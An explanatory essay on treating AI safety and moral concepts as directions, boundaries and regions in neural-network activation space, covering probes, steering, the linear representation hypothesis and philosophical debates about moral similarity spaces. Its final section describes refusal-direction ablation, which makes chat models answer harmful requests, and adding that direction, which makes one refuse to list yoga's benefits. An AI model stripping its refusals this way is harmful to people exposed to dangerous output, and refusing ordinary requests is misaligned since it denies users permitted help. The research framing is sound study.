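# Values and Safety as Directions, Boundaries and Regions in Neural Networks: What the Geometry Captures and Where It Fails

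## Activation space and three ways of placing safety in it

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, some of which vary in an orderly way with the meaning of the text, such as whether a sentence is cheerful, whether a statement is true, or whether a request asks for something harmful. Much AI safety research describes this order geometrically, as a direction for refusal, a boundary between harmful and harmless requests, or a safe region of internal states. Developers shape a model's behavior mostly through training and then judge the result by what the model writes. The geometric approach is attractive because, if safety or values had a location inside the network, developers could check them there, and perhaps adjust them, before the model produced any output.

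### Points and angles

A model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of other tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports experiments on Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A prompt of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,600 activations in this model, and representing the prompt with a single activation requires picking one or averaging several.

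The 4,096 numbers in an activation can be treated as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called activation space or representation space. The arithmetic is the same as in two dimensions. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, so (5, 2) · (6, 3) = 30 + 6 = 36. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For the pair above, it is about 0.997.

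*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs to a model that handles both images and text, and compares the cosine similarity of safe–safe, unsafe–unsafe and mixed pairs at every layer. Layers where the mixed pairs are consistently further apart in angle than both kinds of matching pair are candidates for closer study.

### Eight prompts on graph paper

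Suppose each activation in a network had only two numbers, and eight prompts produced the invented coordinates below. The last column depends on a direction v, calculated in the next paragraph.

| Prompt | Class | Activation h | v · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock while she is away? | harmful | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| Write a scam email that poses as a bank | harmful | (5, 2) | 5.2 |
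| How do I build a pipe bomb? | harmful | (6, 3) | 6.6 |
| Plan how I can follow my ex without her noticing | harmful | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| How do I pick my own lock? | harmless | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | harmless | (0, −1) | −0.6 |
| Write an email asking my bank for a new card | harmless | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| Suggest a walk for Sunday | harmless | (1, −1) | 0.2 |

The harmful points average (5, 3) and the harmless ones (1, 0). Subtracting gives the difference in means, (4, 3), an arrow of length 5 from the harmless mean to the harmful mean. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). "Direction" here means a vector of length 1, like v. The dot product v · h, also called the projection of h onto v, measures how far an activation h extends along that direction.

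Braun does the same with real activations. One prompt offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun fills in the impatient answer and records the activation at layer 13, repeats this with the patient answer, and subtracts one activation from the other. The average difference over 250 such prompts is the vector for short-sighted choice. Averaging the activations for each type of answer first and then subtracting gives the same vector.

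The projection is 3.3 halfway between the two group averages. The points where 0.8x + 0.6y = 3.3 form a straight line that separates the four harmful prompts from the four harmless ones. The same kind of equation gives a plane in three dimensions and a flat surface called a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions. Two classes are linearly separable if one hyperplane can divide them without error. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns a dividing surface from labelled activations. It doesn't have to use the difference in means. Here it could also learn the vertical line x = 3, which sorts all eight prompts correctly too.

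Steering changes the activation while the model runs, usually by replacing h with h + αv for some strength α. Take the request for a new bank card, at (2, 0), and let α be 3. The new activation is (4.4, 1.8) and its projection is 4.6, well past the line. Braun adds the whole difference in means instead of a unit vector, which would move the bank-card request to (6, 3), the same point as the pipe-bomb prompt. In either case, the model will now refuse a customer who wants a new card, but only if the projection determines whether it refuses.

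### Direction, boundary, region

When safety is represented as a direction, it is a matter of degree. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), a study of image generation, computes a safety direction from pairs of prompts that describe the same scene but differ in one policy-sensitive attribute. It subtracts the unsafe prompt's activation from the safe prompt's, then averages the differences over all pairs. This direction points towards safety and the one in the table points towards harm, but the sign is a convention. A direction alone has no threshold separating safe from unsafe. It also has no endpoint, so if safety were only a direction, moving further towards the safe side would always be safer.

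A boundary adds the threshold. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal boundary" inside a "safety subspace", which is a flat slice of activation space spanned by a few directions. Activations on one side of the boundary lead to refusals. According to the paper, models that accept images have a known weakness because harmful requests containing a picture tend to land on the other side. The paper also describes activations as "inside" the boundary. For a single flat surface, this can only mean "on the refusing side", though the word already suggests an enclosure.

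A region encloses part of the space with several limits that must all hold. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) fits regions of different shapes, including cones, cylinders and polytopes (regions with flat sides). On the graph paper, let the safe region be the rectangle with x between −2 and 3 and y between −3 and 2.5. All four harmless prompts lie in it. A ninth prompt at (0, 5) has a projection on v of 3.0, so it falls on the harmless side of the line, but it is far outside the rectangle. Steering can also overshoot the region. Subtracting 4v from the scam email at (5, 2) moves it to (1.8, −0.4), inside the rectangle, but subtracting 10v moves it to (−3, −4), beyond the opposite corner.

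These pictures locate safety in activation space but don't specify what an activation's location implies. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) divides the field into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes the activations to alter behaviour. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) also treats the two as distinct steps. A claim about reading is that an observer can tell from an activation's position whether a request is harmful, while a claim about control is that moving the activation changes what the model does.

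People who speak of a model's values usually also mean that the structure is part of what the model is aiming at and would guide it in untested situations. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, illustrates the difference with a search for honesty. A researcher may instruct a model to be honest, then to be dishonest, and compare the activations. If the model were trying to deceive, the instruction to be honest might activate "the human wants me to be honest" rather than "I will be honest". A probe trained on those activations could be perfectly accurate and still detect only what the user had asked for.

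So "safety is a direction" can be a claim about reading activations, controlling behavior or the model's values, and the same is true of claims about boundaries and regions. Probe accuracy is evidence about reading and steering experiments are evidence about control, but neither settles claims about values.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) describe it as the idea that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. A "feature" here is roughly any property of the input that somebody might want to measure. Sparse autoencoders assume the hypothesis by design, because they are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

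The weak form of the hypothesis says that networks represent some features as directions, and the strong form says they represent every feature they use this way. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and several exist. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle. The problem with the weak form is that no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that some features are directions.

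A 4,096-dimensional space can represent more than 4,096 concepts if their directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) analyzes the case where a small error is tolerable and at most k of the m possible features are active at once. On the order of k² log m dimensions are then enough for a linear probe to recover every feature, and nearly that many are necessary. Because this requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Lack of space therefore doesn't rule out a direction for safety, or one for each of a thousand moral considerations, as long as few of them are active together.

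How much the linear representation hypothesis supports a given study's conclusions depends on how the study defines it and which layer it examines. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that its definitions were inconsistent. For example, one study of "gender" may test whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", while another looks for gender bias in sentences about nurses. The mathematical arguments for linearity concern a network's last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

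Their clearest example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. The network held the information about the board in both cases, but whether that information counted as linear depended on how the experimenters defined the feature.

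Lee and colleagues ask that every claim specify the model, the location inside it, the feature, and the distribution of inputs used for the test. A feature is then linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it on those inputs with an average error below a stated tolerance. By this standard, "safety is linearly represented in language models" is too vague to be true or false. An example of a claim that meets the standard is "A linear probe at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat recovers the label 'harmful' with at most 5 per cent error on prompts from this dataset."

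### What the pictures take for granted

All three approaches treat the property in question as a function of the activation. For a fixed model, the activation depends only on the input. If a nurse and a poisoner type exactly the same question about a fatal dose, both questions produce the same activation, so no direction, boundary or region can distinguish the two people. Garg and colleagues make this restriction explicit by defining a feature as a function of the input text. The model may still estimate how likely harm is, as a person in its position would often have to do. But where the right answer depends on facts outside the text, the geometry can at best capture that estimate.

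A direction also has to keep its meaning across contexts. Braun calls this universality and illustrates it with word vectors, where the step from "actress" to "actor" should run parallel to the steps from "woman" to "man" and from the German "Frau" to "Mann". Universality is one of several properties, each stronger than the last, that people may mean when they call a feature linear. The weakest is that the feature correlates with the projection onto the direction in some contexts. Stronger ones are that the feature's strength rises steadily with distance along the direction, and that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Braun thinks partial success is often enough for steering, but also suggests that the geometry may shift with topic or style, so that a vector learned on one set of prompts fails on another.

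Control also requires that the network use the direction. Lee and colleagues separate the forming of a representation from its use: a probe can show that information is present at a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, points out that layers add their updates together. But every layer after the intervention computes its own update non-linearly from the altered activation, so an added vector v may not pass through unchanged. Adding v often works anyway, but this is an experimental finding about trained networks and has to be shown separately for each method.

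A network can have more than one safety direction. Two different lines divided the eight prompts, and a new prompt at (3.5, 0) would count as harmful by the vertical line and harmless by the slanted one. Garg and colleagues show that even in the ideal case, a feature can have two vectors, one to write it and one to read it. If the network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the vector that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" is (1, −1), since its dot product with the first is 1 and with the second 0. This vector is at 45 degrees to the one that writes "cat", and in high dimensions the two can be almost perpendicular. The best direction for a probe may therefore be a poor one for steering. Wehner and colleagues add that quite different vectors can steer the same concept, so a vector that steers a concept does not necessarily represent it.

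Finally, separate conditions have to combine by addition. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), treats this as the core of the hypothesis, more important than whether each feature has a single dimension. On his account, features combine by adding their vectors, and a feature grows stronger by scaling its vector up. If that fails, Olah writes, "it's back to the drawing board". Steering vectors combine imperfectly in practice. Wehner and colleagues report that adding several at once weakens their effects and does more damage to the model's other abilities.

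Suppose a rule of conduct involves two directions, one for "this text reveals a home address" and another for "the person has agreed". A score that adds the two gives agreement the same credit whether or not the text reveals an address, but people think agreement should count only when it does.

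## Moral concepts as regions in a similarity space: the philosophical debate

The rule about home addresses has only two conditions, yet a simple sum gets it wrong, and most moral concepts are much messier. Philosophers debated whether such concepts have a describable shape long before anyone looked for a safety direction in a language model, and some used neural networks to make their case. On one view, learning right from wrong means learning to place situations in a space where similar ones lie close together. Opponents reply that cruel acts may have nothing in common that a person could describe without using the concept of cruelty.

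### Churchland's moral state space

The philosopher Paul Churchland began using artificial neural networks as models of the brain in the 1980s. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) points out that he argues the same way in several fields. He objects that philosophers treat knowledge as sentences linked by logic, and then he redescribes that knowledge in terms of networks.

In ethics, the sentences are moral rules. Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), collects evidence that people and animals can behave well without them. An adult chimpanzee will take stolen food from a juvenile and return it to the infant that lost it. A relative of Churchland's lost all language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly. A congressman who went on television to defend displaying the Ten Commandments could name only three of them. Nobody becomes a good basketball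 player by memorising 10,000 rules. These examples make it hard to believe that people behave well by consulting a list of rules, but they don't show what form the unstated knowledge takes or whether somebody else could write it down as a rule.

Churchland's proposal starts from a small network trained to recognise faces. Training divides the activation space of its middle layer into a region for faces and one for everything else, then divides the face region into male and female, with a "hot spot" for each person the network has learned to name. Churchland suggests that moral learning divides a space in the brain in the same way. Morally significant acts separate from insignificant ones, and bad acts from praiseworthy ones. The bad region contains smaller regions for lying, cheating, betraying and so on, each centred on a typical example, or prototype. A person perceives an act as a betrayal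 when the activation it causes falls close enough to the prototype of betrayal.

The account also covers moral ambiguity and argument. A situation is ambiguous if it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible responses. In an argument about abortion, one person stresses that an early fetus resembles a mindless cluster of cells, and another that it resembles a tiny person. Churchland describes each as trying to push the other's activation towards a different prototype. The account was a research programme, and Churchland labelled the diagram of the moral space "conjectural". Churchland also denied that a theory of the brain could replace moral theory, since it would explain how people come to hold a view of justice but not which view is correct.

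Matthew J. Brown, who wrote a dissertation under Churchland, thinks the picture fits today's language models with only small changes. In *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Brown treats concepts as dense regions of activation space and argues that the newer network designs make little philosophical difference. Brown acknowledges that Churchland's networks mostly processed images and sounds, while a language model gets its knowledge of the world secondhand, from text. Its moral map would therefore represent how people write about right and wrong.

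### Conceptual spaces and convexity

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a related theory of a space whose dimensions are qualities people perceive, with no reference to neurons. Colours, the standard example, vary in hue, chroma (roughly, intensity) and lightness, and the distance between two shades in that three-dimensional space represents how different they look. A concept such as "blue" is a region of the space. Children can learn such concepts quickly because they need only a few prototypes. They count a penguin as a bird because it resembles crows and other typical birds more than it resembles typical fish.

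Gärdenfors adds that the region for a natural concept must be convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If two shades are both blue, every shade between them is blue too. This makes concepts easier to learn, because someone who has seen two examples can infer that everything between them also belongs to the concept.

Gärdenfors did not apply the theory to ethics, and convexity is a strong assumption for moral concepts. On a scale of willingness to take risks that runs from cowardice through courage to recklessness, courage is convex but its absence is not, because the line from cowardice to recklessness passes through courage. If permissible and impermissible acts each formed a convex region, and together they filled the space, the boundary between them would have to be flat. If it curved, a straight line between two points in one region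 could pass through the other. Requiring both regions to be convex therefore amounts to requiring that they be linearly separable.

### Peterson's Voronoi cells

Martin Peterson brought this geometry into ethics in a 2017 book on the ethics of technology, and a review of the book, *Martin Peterson* (Lokhorst, 2018), quotes his procedure. It begins with paradigm cases, where there is almost no doubt what people ought to do and why. For each one, the analyst finds the principle that best explains the verdict. People then compare all cases, including new ones, for moral similarity, and the analyst assigns every point in the resulting space to its nearest paradigm. This division is called a Voronoi tessellation, and each piece is a Voronoi cell.

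A new case falls under the principle of the cell that contains it, but the cell doesn't always determine the verdict. If a case is in the cell for cost-benefit analysis, somebody still has to add up the costs and benefits.

Peterson later proposed using the method to align autonomous systems with human values. A machine would compare its situation with the paradigm cases and apply the principle of the closest one, so its designers would not first have to write a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every outcome. Peterson notes that no ordinary utility function can reproduce an ethical theory that ranks some options infinitely above others, or one that ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

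The boundary between two cells follows from the definition. Let the paradigms be the points a and b. A point x belongs to b when it is closer to b than to a, that is, when |x − b|² < |x − a|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves

(b − a) · x > (|b|² − |a|²) / 2.

The boundary, where the two sides are equal, is therefore flat. It is the perpendicular bisector of the line segment joining a and b, and its normal, the vector at right angles to it, is b − a.

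This is the construction used with the eight prompts. If a is the harmless mean (1, 0) and b is the harmful mean (5, 3), then b − a is (4, 3), the difference in means. The midpoint is (3, 1.5), and its projection on v is 3.3, the same threshold as before. Peterson allows the analyst to place a paradigm at the average position of the cases to which people have already applied its principle. With two principles and paradigms placed this way, Peterson's boundary is the difference-in-means boundary.

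With more paradigms, each cell is the set of points that satisfy several such inequalities, which is a convex polytope. Some safety methods for language models learn this kind of shape from examples. But a concept may need more than one paradigm. For example, a bomb-disposal instructor's exam question about pipe bombs could be a second harmless paradigm, at (9, 6). The harmful cell would then be the strip where the projection on v lies between 3.3 and 8.3. The harmful paradigm, (5, 3), is halfway between the two harmless ones, so the harmless region is no longer convex, and moving along v leads from harmless to harmful and back.

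### Do people share a moral space?

The construction depends on judgments of moral similarity, and Lokhorst asks what the judges are supposed to compare. Two cases may be similar in how catastrophic their consequences could be but quite different in fairness. Lokhorst lists more than a hundred virtues that could each serve as a standard of comparison, and also asks why Peterson uses five principles, since four or six would divide the space just as well. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, another reviewer of the book, argues that each person probably relies on a private standard. Averaging people's answers would then produce a shared label for moral similarity, but "no common concept".

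Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, responded with a survey of 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University. They wrote ten cases, two for each of five principles. Each student rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases on a seven-point scale and chose which principle, if any, should apply to each case. Students given version A chose principles first, while those given version B rated similarity before seeing the principles. Verheyen and Peterson kept 173 responses to version A and 219 to version B, after excluding students who failed attention checks, didn't understand the instructions or admitted to low effort.

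| Principle | Cases written for it | Students who chose it (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Funding the cheapest car safety feature first | 58% / 68% |
| | Cutting CO₂ at a cost above the damage prevented | 46% / 55% |
| Precaution | Launching the Challenger space shuttle despite an unproven warning | 86% / 82% |
| | Banning a solvent suspected of causing cancer | 86% / 79% |
| Sustainability | Building a water reservoir in Florida | 75% / 76% |
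| | Expanding biofuel production | 73% / 76% |
| Autonomy | Censoring the internet in China | 83% / 81% |
| | Overriding a Texas city's ban on fracking | 69% / 78% |
| Fairness | Subsidising rural broadband | 65% / 66% |
| | Not compensating the neighbours of a rocket launchpad | 62% / 59% |

The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case. To build the space, Verheyen and Peterson averaged the similarity ratings and used multidimensional scaling, which positions the cases so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called stress, was 0.088 in three dimensions for both versions, compared with an average of 0.140 for random data and a cut-off of 0.092 (lower is better). The two cases for each principle were close together in both versions. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped.

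So the averages have a structure that random answers would be unlikely to produce. Individual students agreed much less, with an average correlation between two students' ratings of only 0.29 in version A and 0.23 in version B. Just 9 per cent of students matched all ten cases to the intended principles. Small groups often gave no reliable map. Between 30 and 50 per cent of samples of 20 students failed at least one statistical test, depending on the version and the number of dimensions, while nearly all samples of 80 passed in most conditions. Verheyen and Peterson also fitted a model in which students share a common space but each gives its dimensions different weights. No student's weights were close to zero, which is some evidence against Shrader-Frechette's suspicion that people were answering unrelated questions.

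A further test is more damaging to the Voronoi account. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible sets of five cases had no more structure than shuffled ratings. Most of the structure in the full map therefore came from each case lying near its partner. The boundaries between Voronoi cells depend instead on where the paradigms of different principles lie relative to one another, and the scaling fitted those longer distances less well. The distances aren't pure noise, since a map built from the students' choices of principle had a similar layout. But the survey supports the existence of five clusters better than it supports any particular border between them, though the researchers had picked the cases to form five pairs.

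Verheyen and Peterson accept that their map describes moral opinion and cannot by itself show what anyone ought to do, and that it leaves out how one duty is weighed against another. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that a duty such as keeping a promise is binding only if no stronger duty overrides it. A similarity rating records the result of that weighing. Using several paradigms per principle allows the regions to overlap, and a case can then fall partly under precaution and partly under cost-benefit, but this doesn't explain which principle should take priority.

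Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had raised an objection like Shrader-Frechette's against Churchland in the 1990s. They argued that if a concept is a position in a space, two people share the concept only if their spaces have the same dimensions. No two brains have the same neurons, and Churchland had not explained what would make a dimension in one the same as a dimension in another. Laakso and Cottrell replied in 2000 that one can instead compare the distances between points within each space. The points (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart, and so are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 5), although the first pair is in a two-dimensional space and the second is in a three-dimensional one. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks of different sizes, with different codings of the input, to classify colours, and found that the distances between the same colours were highly correlated across networks. This shows how two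 systems can share an arrangement without sharing any dimensions. The comparison requires inputs that both systems have processed. For moral cases, the survey suggests that two people's arrangements may agree only loosely.

Andy Clark accepts the general picture of state spaces and pattern recognition. In *Making Moral Space*, a reply to Churchland, he traces their disagreement to the role of moral talk and to how they conceive of morality and moral progress. Clark thinks people work out moral solutions together partly by stating principles and exchanging reasons, so moral talk is more than a rough summary of skills they already have. A prototype can explain why somebody sees an act as a betrayal, but not how that person could justify the judgment to someone who sees the act differently, or how the two might agree to redraw the boundary.

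### The shapelessness thesis

So far the dispute has been about which space to use and who shares it. A more radical objection is the "shapelessness thesis", which Väyrynen states carefully in *Shapelessness in Context*. According to this thesis, no real similarity that anyone could specify in non-evaluative terms unites all the actual and possible things to which an evaluative term such as "cruel" or "wrong" correctly applies. The idea goes back to a 1981 paper by John McDowell.

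Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's example of cruelty. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but inflicting pain during a spinal tap usually isn't. Little claims that nobody can say what the cruel acts share, and why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin adds that there always seem to be more qualifications. Refusing to share chocolate with a child may be cruel, but it may be kind if the child's teeth are at risk, and sharing it may still be kinder if somebody has just hurt the child's feelings.

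The thesis is compatible with supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A list that paired every possible complete non-moral description with a verdict would satisfy supervenience, even if the entries followed no pattern. McDowell argued that someone who had memorised part of such a list might be unable to continue it without understanding the moral term.

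Many defenders of shapelessness also accept holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one context and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. A promise to do something is usually a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the promise was to commit a crime. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that the two views go together, focusing on "thick" concepts such as tactfulness, which evaluate an act and also seem to describe it. On Roberts's account, anyone who denies that such concepts split into a description plus a judgment of good or bad is committed to shapelessness, and through it to holism and particularism. Particularism, in the version most relevant here, is the view that no set of true principles connects the non-moral facts to moral verdicts. Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness implies particularism, since there could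 still be many separate principles that hold "all else equal", even if the features they mention have nothing in common.

A reason that counts for an act in one case and against it in another is a problem for a weighted sum of features, just as the rule about home addresses was. It is a separate question whether a network could first compute new features from the old ones and then add those up.

### Does a learnable concept need a pattern?

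*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) sets out and answers an argument that Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made against the particularists in 2000. They argue that people learn a moral word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, so they must have picked up on a pattern that the cases share. The pattern may be extremely complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives, as it perhaps is for games. Jackson and colleagues add that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts had no pattern in their natural properties, it would be incredible that people call all of them, and only them, right. This is also why people expect defenders of abortion who oppose infanticide to identify a difference between the two cases that explains the different verdicts.

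Tsu offers several explanations of how people could master a concept without grasping a feature common to all its instances. They might learn prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins, which suggests they weren't checking for one feature that all birds share. Or they might learn defaults that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", and drop the default when told that a bird is a penguin. Following McDowell, Tsu also suggests that the unity of a concept might come from a shared way of life. Someone from outside China could watch several adults dance in bright clothes for their aged parents and see what the performances have in common, without understanding why they are acts of filial piety.

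By appealing to prototypes, Tsu removes the need for a feature that every member has, but concedes more than Tsu seems to want. A region around a prototype is still a pattern, and it is the kind that Churchland and Peterson are looking for. Tsu's final argument is a better defense of shapelessness. People apply the word "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Whether the two count as similar depends on the measure of similarity, and Jackson and colleagues haven't said which measure they mean. Until they do, the claim that right acts must resemble one another is too vague to refute anyone.

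Väyrynen instead asks what would follow if the thesis were true. It may be just as hard to state what makes something painful, a horse or red without using the concept itself. Biologists classify body structures by their form and role, although the underlying genes and cells can vary. None of these concepts is evaluative. If moral concepts also go beyond what other descriptions can capture, that may show that they can't be reduced to anything else, but it doesn't show that morality is special. Väyrynen also reports finding no direct argument for the thesis in the literature, only the observation that it might be true.

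This is encouraging for geometric methods. Networks recognise horses in photographs without anyone having first defined a horse in terms of pixels. Shapelessness of the ordinary sort would therefore not stop a network from recognising cruelty, though it would be a problem for anyone who hoped to write the boundary down in advance.

### A network trained on moral cases

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea on a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, and combines an action (killing or allowing to die) with motives and consequences from a short list, such as revenge, self-defence or saving many innocent lives. The network receives each case one phrase at a time and copies the values of its 24 middle-layer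 units into a short-term memory, so that earlier phrases affect how it processes later ones. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, then tested it on another 267.

Guarini applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in data, to the middle-layer activations for all the cases. The leading direction separated permissible cases from impermissible ones, although the network's training had not specified which cases were similar. Killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

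Some of Guarini's cases involve a person who kills to escape an imposed burden. He modelled them on a debate about abortion, in which Judith Jarvis Thomson compared pregnancy after rape to waking up connected to a sick violinist who will die without the use of one's kidneys. The training labels allowed a person to let another die to escape such a burden, but not to kill. The network accordingly classified all the killing cases as impermissible. But when Guarini measured the distance from one of these cases to each group in the middle layer, it was closer to the permissible group. He used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group is spread in each direction.

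Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour at both stages of the network, but escaping the burden outweighs killing in the middle layer, while killing outweighs it at the output. Two further tests support this. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", on its own, as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the action with a meaningless vector and kept only the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. The result also illustrates the gap between reading and control, because an observer who judged the case by its neighbours in the middle layer would have predicted the wrong verdict.

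From this, Guarini argues for a position between fixed weights and full holism, in which a feature can count in a constant direction while other features strengthen or weaken its effect. For example, planning a killing in advance makes a bank robbery worse, but careful planning in a war of self-defence may keep the killing within limits. Guarini supports the view with a case about people trapped in a cave behind someone stuck in the exit. Getting out might require killing that person, gravely wounding them, or merely asking them to move. Killing seems morally closer to wounding than to asking, even if all three are permissible. This would be hard to explain if the need to save everyone completely cancelled the wrongness of killing.

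Guarini objects to the most extreme holism, on which features have no default effect, because nothing learned from old cases would carry over to new ones. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also by Guarini, raises similar doubts about using neural networks to support Dancy. But Dancy's considered view allows defaults that the context can reverse, and the Moral Case Classifier doesn't rule that out. A network of 24 units trained on a few dozen artificial cases shows what one learned space looks like, but it can't show that every moral concept has a space of this kind. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) adds that the network's space contains reasons only implicitly and that the network cannot offer them to anyone, so Clark's point about moral talk still stands.

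### Shapeless in which space?

Guarini's network also had a much easier task because a person had already picked out the morally relevant features. Its inputs were phrases like "freedom from an imposed burden". If they had instead described the same events as bodily movements, or as a transcript of what everyone said, the network would have had to identify those features itself.

The shapelessness thesis concerns descriptive spaces, whose dimensions can be specified without relying on the moral concept, such as the force of a blow, the number of people present or the words spoken. An activation space is different if people's moral judgments helped to form it. Guarini's labels supplied such judgments explicitly, and a language model learns from text in which people constantly call acts cruel, fair or unforgivable. If cruel acts formed a neat region in the model's middle layers, McDowell could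 say that the model had picked up the concept from those who use it, much as a child does. A concept can therefore be shapeless in every descriptive space and still have a simple shape in a learned one. Finding that shape wouldn't refute McDowell, whose thesis doesn't predict that a probe for cruelty will fail.

Jackson and colleagues could reply that a trained network is a finite set of numbers and operations, none of them defined in terms of cruelty. If it classified every possible case correctly, its formula would pick out exactly the cruel acts in non-moral terms, however it was trained. The two sides would then disagree about whether a formula with billions of terms counts as a real similarity among the acts or only as a very compressed list. Väyrynen's version of the thesis favours Jackson and colleagues in that complexity alone doesn't make a concept shapeless, but McDowell has support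 from its requirement that the similarity make sense independently of the moral term.

In practice, no network classifies every possible case, and separating a finite set of them proves little, because adding a coordinate that is 1 for the cruel acts and 0 for the others always makes the two groups linearly separable. The separation is informative only if acts left out of the training also fall on the correct side. A more direct test of shapelessness would train a network only on descriptions free of moral vocabulary, give it some labelled examples of cruelty, and check whether it could identify new ones of unfamiliar kinds. If it could, that would be evidence of a pattern that an outsider could find. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might have been too small.

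## Refusal as a direction

Refusal is a much easier first test of the geometric approach than cruelty, because people disagree about which acts are cruel and a chat model rarely has to act on that judgment. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, the refusals often contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and anyone can download lists of requests that should or shouldn't trigger them. An experimenter can change an activation and count how often the model still declines. Refusal became the standard case for claims about the geometry of safety because it is convenient to study, although declining requests is only a small part of behaving well.

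### One direction in thirteen models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had steered models with contrast vectors and looked for representations of harmfulness. The paper's new claim was that a single direction in each model controlled refusal.

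To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. They recorded activations at the tokens that the chat template adds after the instruction, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started its reply. Each combination of layer and token position gave one candidate vector. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else.

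Removing a direction means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it. On the graph paper used earlier, the scam-email prompt at (5, 2) has a projection of 5.2 on v. Subtracting 5.2v leaves (0.84, −1.12), whose projection on v is 0. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, models that had declined nearly all of 100 new harmful requests began to answer them. When they added the direction instead, models declined harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

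Arditi and colleagues called the direction "necessary and sufficient" for refusal because removing it largely stopped refusals and adding it produced refusals where there had been none. Both claims are about control on the models and prompts tested, and neither rules out other directions that would pass the same tests. Removing the direction also did not always stop refusals. Llama 2 70B, with the direction removed, produced harmful answers to only 4.4 per cent of a second set of requests when given its standard system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message), compared with 62.9 per cent without that prompt.

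The models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic barely changed, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently. Some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

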